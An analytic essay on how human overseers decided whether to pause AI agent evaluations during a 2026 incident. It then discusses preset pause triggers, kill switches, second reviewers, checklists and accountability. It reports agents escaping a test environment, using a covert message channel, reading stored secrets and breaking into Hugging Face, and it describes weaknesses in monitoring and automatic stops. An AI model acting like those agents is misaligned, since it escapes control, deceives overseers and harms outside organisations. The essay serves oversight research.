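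Fear of the agents would have made the staff more likely to stop, so either they felt little fear or something outweighed it. They may have had good reason to feel little, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and an alert is therefore less informative than it would be elsewhere.

Suppose that 1% of runs go dangerously wrong and that the alarm goes off in 90% of those. If it also goes off in 30% of harmless hacking tests, only about 3% of alerts will come from dangerous runs. On an ordinary office network, where harmless activity might set off the alarm 1% of the time, the share would be about 48%.

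A 3% risk would still justify stopping the evaluation if the harm were 49 times as bad as a needless stop. But staff who trusted the test environment to contain any damage could have thought the harm only ten times as bad, which raises the risk needed to justify stopping to about 9%. Even without any influence from emotion, they would then have let the evaluation run because they had misjudged how far the harm could spread.

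Anticipated regret could also have contributed. Evaluations normally run to the end, so wrongly interrupting one might have seemed more embarrassing than wrongly letting it continue. Urgency may have played a part too, if the staff had other alerts to clear. The 27th was a Saturday, so they may have had fewer colleagues to consult. Decision inertia is a poor explanation, because the staff made a decision rather than repeatedly putting it off.

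OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, blamed weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on to the right people. The two documents differ slightly on how serious these weaknesses were. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

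Stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the break-in, which happened in later runs and by a different route. It also would not have undone what the research model learned in training while agents had the unauthorised channel. If stopping the run had a one in ten chance of preventing the later harm, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 17%. The main benefit of stopping might have been to make somebody senior ask why it was necessary.

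### Repair, resumption and shutdown in July

On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents disabled a service that the research environment relied on. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs over two days. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Staff acted faster on 5 July than on 27 June. The evidence was much clearer by then, and the service had already failed, so taking it offline caused almost no further disruption. These two facts can explain the difference without emotion.

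The decision to resume is harder to interpret. In one experiment on fear of electric shocks, people took more risks once the threat had passed, and relief at having fixed the problem could have had a similar effect. People waiting for the results may also have wanted the evaluations to restart. But resuming was reasonable given what OpenAI says its leaders knew. They had repaired the fault they had found, and the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message channel or understand why it mattered.

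OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, gave the same account in public, writing on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," WIRED reported. Some employees did know, because those who responded to the alert on 27 June had linked it to the covert channel. WIRED found no clear explanation of why the news hadn't reached Stuckey and the other executives.

Two equally calm leaders could have reached opposite decisions only because one lacked information. A leader who believed that the repairs had closed the only way out might have put the probability of serious harm at 1%, below the 2% threshold. One who also knew that agents had been sharing methods for weeks might have put it at 10% and kept the evaluations off.

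By 8 July agents were outside the test environment again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI's staff, who apparently did not yet suspect their own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

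The next alert came at 12.03 p.m. (UTC) on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active evaluations at 5.37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, the agents got much further into OpenAI's own systems. By 2.43 p.m. they were reading what turned out to be 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI now expects a pause within half an hour of its most severe alerts, unless responders can rule out a real problem. A pause that soon after this alert would have come about two hours before 2.43 p.m.

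On 20 July staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, blocked the evaluation completely and reduced network access. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, although staff found and shut down another copy on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

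This order is roughly what the threshold formula recommends. Stopping an evaluation loses little, because staff can run it again. If abandoning a model loses 20 times as much, the threshold rises from 2% to about 29%, so a developer should require stronger evidence first. OpenAI had that evidence by 25 July. But reluctance to give up an expensive model would also have delayed abandoning it until last, and the dates are not enough to tell whether OpenAI was waiting for evidence or was reluctant.

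Outside pressure was growing at the same time. On 25 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have crossed a danger level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI ended the research model's training the same day. The timing does not show that criticism caused the decision, which could have been under way for days.

### Pauses in August and September

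OpenAI's later decisions involved more time. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI used the pause to test and strengthen the security of its research systems, and it moved staff to safety work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

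OpenAI paused models other than the research model behind most of the break-in. Fear might explain this, since a frightened company might stop anything that resembles the cause of its fear. But OpenAI also had a good reason to look beyond one model. Its investigation had found that training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and a fault in the training method could affect other models too.

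The break-in also changed who could expect blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Suppose that in June an overseer feared some blame, but only for stopping a system needlessly. In the earlier example, that put the felt threshold at about 9%. If by August the overseer also feared a great deal of blame for failing to stop a harmful one, the threshold would have fallen to about 5%. The same overseer would have let a system with a 6% chance of serious harm run in June but stopped it in August.

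Anthropic made a similar choice. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The evidence supported halting the evaluations, since the fault had occurred there. OpenAI's pause may also have made halting seem more normal and therefore less likely to cause regret.

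OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI responded to unauthorised activity far more broadly than it had on 27 June.

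On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Commercial pressure favoured launching GPT-6.1. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other to sell shares to the public. Fear could have helped OpenAI overcome that pressure, but general alarm would not explain why it had begun releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The reported test results give a more specific reason for treating GPT-6.1 differently.

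### Comparing the explanations

The table compares each decision with what three emotional explanations would predict, and with what OpenAI and others have said about the information available.

| Decision | Fear of the system | Urgency | Anticipated regret | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the evaluation run (27 June) | Predicts a stop | Fits if staff had to clear the alert quickly | Fits if a needless stop seemed worse | Fits: earlier warnings had not reached the right people |
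| Resume evaluations (7 July) | Predicts more delay, although relief would fit | Fits if people were waiting for results | Fits if further delay seemed hard to justify | Fits: leaders did not know about the message channel |
| Stop the evaluations (19–20 July) | Fits | Fits | Fits if a missed stop seemed worse | Fits: a new alert and clearer evidence |
| End the research model's training (25 July) | Fits | Weak fit, five days after the discovery | Fits | Fits: staff had traced the break-in to its agents |
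| Pause training or testing (August and September) | Fits | Weak fit in August, better in September | Fits | Fits: July had shown what agents could do |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Fits | Pressure to launch predicts release | Fits | Fits: poor results in internal tests |

Anticipated regret fits every row, but only because we can choose afterwards which regret the staff had in mind. It would have fitted the opposite decisions equally well, so we learn very little from it. Fear fits if it was weak in June and strong from 19 July onwards. But the evidence of danger grew over the same period, so we can't tell from the dates whether the staff acted out of fear or responded calmly to the facts.

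Information is the only explanation that the published record directly supports. OpenAI's current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI calculated that if the system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because a failure to pass on information sounds more forgivable than a decision to ignore it. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine how the models behaved. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. A note from 27 June recording the responders' estimate of the risk and what they thought they would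 lose by stopping would be better evidence of their reasoning than any later interview.

OpenAI's usual way of working, rather than emotion, could also explain the decision of 27 June. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error and that this "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, staff may have let the evaluation run because the company usually fixed problems after they appeared.

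A rush to launch is a weaker explanation for what happened in June, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. The rush could still have had an indirect effect, since the same tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards its products need.

### Fear of speaking up

Some people at the AI companies were emotional that summer and autumn. The Hindustan Times article describes OpenAI researchers as euphoric in September over a mathematical result, and reports a "growing sense of dread" inside the companies. The title of The Information's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* suggests that the July attack had already frightened staff. This evidence doesn't show what the decision-makers felt, and the dread may have been a reasonable reaction to what had happened.

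Employees' fear can affect a shutdown decision even if the overseer is calm, because frightened people may not report bad news. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

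The letter gives only the researchers' side, but it is evidence against fear being the reason the warnings of May and June went no further. The three wrote that until their dismissal, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If they are right about conditions before and after their dismissal, the warnings were lost while people felt free to speak, and the next one could be less likely to reach anyone with the authority to stop a system.

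## Measures that limit the influence of emotion

Organisations can limit the influence of emotion by settling part of a decision before an alarm goes off and by changing how people work once it has. They can't stop overseers from having emotions, and they would lose some useful warnings if they could.

### Deciding in advance

Calm people are bad at predicting what they will do when they are frightened, angry or in pain. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. The term also covers the reverse error, in which people feeling a strong emotion underestimate how differently they will see things once it has passed.

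In an experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, students could earn a dollar by telling a joke in front of their class the following week. Few agreed, and about two-thirds of them backed out when the time came. None of those who had refused changed their minds.

A 2001 study by the psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance is closer to an overseer's problem because it involved standing up to someone with power. They asked young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews, all 25 women who heard the questions answered every one. Women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but those who sat through it were more likely to feel afraid. An overseer who is calm may likewise overestimate their willingness to stop a system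 over a senior manager's objections.

People don't predict their own behaviour well, so it is safer for an organisation to set a rule in advance than to rely on its overseers' judgement in an emergency. One such rule is "if an agent in a closed test environment reaches the internet, pause it". People can then weigh the losses while they are calm, and the overseer only has to recognise the event. The rule also makes pausing the default, which should reduce anticipated regret.

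Plans in this if-then form seem to help people act. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made such plans did better at reaching their goals, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. But most of the goals were personal, such as exercising, and pursuing them is hardly like responding to an emergency.

Preset triggers can also backfire. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. The index fell by 7% on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Researchers who expect a trigger to stop their training run might similarly hurry to finish it.

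Emotion may also affect the people who choose a trigger. A company that writes its rules in the weeks after a disaster may make them so strict that nobody takes them seriously a year later.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a preset trigger for pausing AI activity after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all use of Astra with tools.

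The rule reverses the default, so the on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running on 27 June. They couldn't have done so, because the agents were misusing the network. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the software might not have given the June alert the highest priority, since it was about a port sweep (a search for open connections on a network).

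The deadline should also help against decision inertia. A team that keeps asking for one more log cannot delay indefinitely, because if it is still uncertain after 30 minutes, it has to pause. Someone who fears blame for a needless stop can point to the rule.

Whether the rule is worth the needless pauses depends on how many of the alerts are real. Suppose the teams receive 1,000 severe alerts, of which 50 are real, and can clear 60% of the false ones in time. They then pause 430 times, and 50 of those pauses (12%) are justified, well above the 2% threshold in the running example. If only one of the 1,000 alerts is real, they pause about 400 times, and only 0.25% of the pauses are justified. The rule then does more harm than good, unless a pause is much less harmful than a full stop.

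Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not said how many false alerts have led to interventions. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

False alerts also wear people down. Hospital studies have found that 72% to 99% of clinical alarms are false, and staff learn to ignore them. A team that has cleared fifty false alerts in a row may start clearing them after only a quick glance. In practice, running the system would then be the default again, even though the rule hadn't changed.

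The rule failed in an early case on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the software issued its highest alert at 10.02 and a reviewer saw it at 10.05. Staff should therefore have paused the run by about 10.35, but they did not stop it until 12.34.

An automatic stop should have ended the run but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Perhaps staff assumed that a run the software had not stopped was safe, or that stopping it was no longer their job. In that case, the automatic stop was worse than having none, because people relied on it. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone was too frightened to act.

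OpenAI also found other weaknesses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The monitoring software had rated some escapes as less severe than they were. In other cases, an agent had reached an outside service without finding what it was looking for, and OpenAI's process had counted the attempt as a failure. A rule triggered by a severe alert won't take effect if the incident is rated too low.

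OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Before producing output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop as well, which prevents missed stops but causes some needless ones.

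But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to intervene, and on 20 September the decision seems to have been the slow part. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations when the people it pages don't respond, and its stated goal for severe problems is a fully automatic shutdown. An automatic shutdown would remove emotion from the response to an alarm, but emotion could still affect the people who set the trigger or decide whether to switch it off after repeated false alarms.

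### Pauses that are easy to reverse

A cheap pause makes the overseer's exact estimate less important. With H = 49, cutting the loss from a needless stop from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 2% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 49) ≈ 0.2%.

With the lower threshold, the calm overseer who put the risk at 1% and the frightened one who put it at 3% should both pause the system, so fear no longer changes the decision. That threshold would also just about justify the 400 pauses that caught one danger.

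Pausing an AI system gives people less to regret than shutting it down permanently if they turn out to be wrong. An overseer who feels sorry for the system may also find it easier to pause. If an overseer pauses it out of anger, someone else can soon restart it. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested them on people who oversee AI.

Airline pilots rarely abort a landing after an unstable approach, even though doing so causes fairly little disruption. Similarly, minimizing the disruption from pausing an AI system may not be enough if people feel no alarm.

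Large pauses are also expensive. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and training resumed on 1 October. A figure of 0.1 might suit an hour's pause of one evaluation, but it is far too low for an interruption on this scale.

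A pause can last too long because, once a system is off, omission bias favours keeping it off. Leaving it off now counts as doing nothing, and whoever restarts it can expect the blame if it then does harm. But relief, or colleagues waiting for results, can make people restart too soon. An organisation can guard against both mistakes by deciding in advance what somebody has to check before the system runs again. OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

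### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer can reduce missed stops or needless stops, but not both. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of dangers and wrongly stops 10% of safe runs, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can stop a run alone, a danger gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. But a safe run continues only if neither stops it, so they stop 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of safe runs. If both must agree to stop a run, they stop only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe runs but miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of dangers.

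The last two columns show the total loss from 1,000 cases, with a needless stop counting as 1 and a missed stop as 49.

| Who can stop a run | Dangers missed | Safe runs stopped | Loss if 0.1% of runs are dangerous | Loss if 10% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 20% | 10% | 110 | 1,070 |
| Either of two reviewers | 4% | 19% | 192 | 367 |
| Only both together | 36% | 1% | 28 | 1,773 |

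Letting either reviewer stop a run is better than requiring both to agree when more than about 1.1% of the runs they see are dangerous. If pausing a run causes a tenth of the loss that stopping it does, the figure falls to about 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to let either reviewer pause a system but to require both to approve deleting it. Requiring both to approve a release lets either of them block it.

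A second reviewer can correct for fear or anger that only one of them feels. When both feel it, they are more likely to make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that on one day in ten, something frightens the whole team. On those days each reviewer wrongly stops 55% of safe runs, and on other days only 5%, so each stops 10% on average. If a stop requires both reviewers, they wrongly stop 3.25% of safe runs overall, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. On the frightening days they wrongly stop 30%.

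If two decision-makers talk to each other, alarm can spread from one to the other, along with any mistake behind it. Most of the air-defence team on the USS Vincennes adopted one operator's mistaken identification of an airliner, so the extra people added little evidence.

Calm also spreads from person to person. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it within six minutes. When three students were in the room, someone reported it in only three of eight groups (38%), compared with the 98% expected if each student had acted independently (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, one real participant in ten reported it. Reviewers sitting side by side may reassure each other in the same way, even if either has the authority to stop the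 system.

Reviewers may also read less carefully because they rely on each other. If each of two reviewers then misses 40% of dangers instead of 20%, together they miss 16%, only slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

An organisation can keep a second reviewer's judgement partly independent by asking the reviewer to write down an estimate before hearing the first reviewer's. The second reviewer should also read the original log, since a colleague's summary may repeat the colleague's error. These steps take time, so they suit a decision about restarting or releasing a system better than the first few minutes of an emergency.

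### Checklists and rehearsal

Some of the best evidence on decisions under acute stress comes from operating theatres. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a trial in which 17 surgical teams dealt with 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest. Each team used crisis checklists in half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

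If a crisis required ten such steps and teams missed each one independently, they would complete all ten 54% of the time with a checklist and 7% of the time from memory. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, every team in the trial did better with a checklist.

The participants were trained professionals, but the patient was a mannequin and nobody could die. The researchers didn't measure emotion, so the lists may have helped by reminding people of rare procedures that even a calm team would forget. Such reminders would still be useful to an overseer, whose short list could cover what the agent can reach, whether someone can contain it without shutting it down, and who depends on it. The containment item matters most, because people under stress tend to choose before they have considered all their options.

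Checklists have shown less benefit in real use. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced them for routine surgery, deaths after operations fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. These checklists were not meant for crises, but the result shows that staff can have a checklist without benefiting much from it. An overseer facing an unforeseen kind of failure could also lose time looking for the right checklist.

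In stress exposure training, people practise a task under stressful conditions. A closely related method, stress inoculation training, also teaches them ways to cope. In 1996 Saunders, Driskell and colleagues combined 37 studies of stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants in total. The training correlated with better performance under stress (about 0.30) and with lower anxiety during the task (about 0.37).

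Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) tested practice under pressure with 27 police officers. Before the training, the officers shot less accurately when their opponent fired back with coloured soap cartridges. Among those who then practised against opponents who fired back, accuracy no longer dropped under this pressure, and the benefit lasted at least four months. Officers who practised without the pressure did not improve in the same way. Soap cartridges hurt but don't kill, so the officers never faced the stakes of a real shooting.

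Overseers could rehearse with unannounced drills in which an agent appears to have escaped and a manager phones to ask for the test to continue. These drills would address stress, fear of the unfamiliar and the hot-cold empathy gap, because overseers would find out how they behave under pressure instead of guessing. But if most alarms are drills, overseers may assume that a real one is a drill too.

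### Changing the feeling

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to change how it feels. For instance, a nervous speaker might decide that the audience wants the talk to go well. Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to manage emotion. Reappraisal had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations on people's emotions, while trying not to feel the emotion had practically no effect.

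These figures measure feelings, which can change without decisions getting better. In a 2009 experiment by Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, people gambled with real money. When they thought of each gamble as one of many, as a trader would, they gave less weight to possible losses and had a weaker bodily response when they lost. Giving losses less weight would help an overseer whose dread is out of proportion to the risk, but it would be harmful if the possible loss really was 49 times as bad as a needless stop, because the overseer should then give it a great deal of weight.

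Reappraisal can also calm people who are right to be alarmed. For example, the thought "It's a hacking test, so of course it looks like hacking" is calming, but it would have been wrong on 27 June.

When a feeling has nothing to do with a decision, noticing its source may be enough to limit its influence. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté (2013) tested how well people understood the causes of emotions, then made some of them anxious for a reason unrelated to the choice that followed. The anxious group expected to give a speech on video, while the others prepared a grocery list (Association for Psychological Science, *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*). Anxiety reduced risk-taking more among people who understood emotions poorly. In a second experiment, making participants aware of the source of their anxiety weakened this effect.

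A supervisor could ask an overseer, "Is this about the system, or about something else?" This takes only a few seconds, but the study participants had no system to oversee and were not responsible for anyone's safety. Unrelated fear also had no clear effect on risk-taking in the large film-clip experiment of 2026, so the question may have little to correct. It could do harm if an overseer who is afraid because of something in the log blames the feeling on a bad night's sleep.

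The evidence favours calming down over venting as a way to reduce anger. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had done them would be less angry than one who had not about 67 times in 100. Activities that raise arousal, such as jogging or hitting a bag, had almost no effect on average (0.02 standard deviations).

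The calming activities worked for students and non-students, for criminal offenders and others, and both inside and outside the laboratory. Kjærvik and Bushman did not test whether people then made better decisions about risk. An overseer in an emergency can't take a meditation course, but may have time for a few slow breaths. They could pause the system, then breathe before deciding whether to punish anyone. Calming down has a drawback if the anger is about a real fault, such as a developer hiding a security flaw, because the overseer still needs to report the flaw after the anger has gone.

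### Accountability for the process

Accountability weakened the effect of anger on punishment in the 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to an expert were as angry as the others, but they relied less on their anger.

The effect of accountability depends on whether people are judged by how they decided (process accountability) or by how things turned out (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability improved judgement in some respects, while outcome accountability tended to make it worse.

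A later and much longer study supports the opposite conclusion. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their method were better at sharing what they knew.

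The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, but overseers seldom get such feedback. Suppose an overseer stops every system that has a 3% chance of doing serious harm, which is correct if the threshold for stopping is 2%. About 97 of every 100 systems stopped would have done no serious harm. A manager who judges by outcomes would criticise the overseer for nearly all of these stops, and might praise a colleague who let the same systems run and was lucky 97 times. It would take hundreds of cases to show which of them made better decisions, and few organisations could withstand the accidents that would happen in the meantime.

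Accountability for process therefore suits overseers better, even though it did not produce the best forecasts. It mainly helps against anticipated regret and fear of blame, because an overseer who followed the evidence can defend a stop that turns out to be needless. None of these experiments tested it on people deciding whether to shut something down in an emergency.

Requiring overseers to explain their decisions can also slow them down. An overseer who expects to defend every sentence may spend the first ten minutes documenting the case while an agent copies patient records. The organisation could ask for one line at the time, with the estimated risk and the main reason for it, and leave the rest until the system is paused. It would have to ask for the same line when an overseer lets a system run, because otherwise overseers could avoid the paperwork by not stopping the system.
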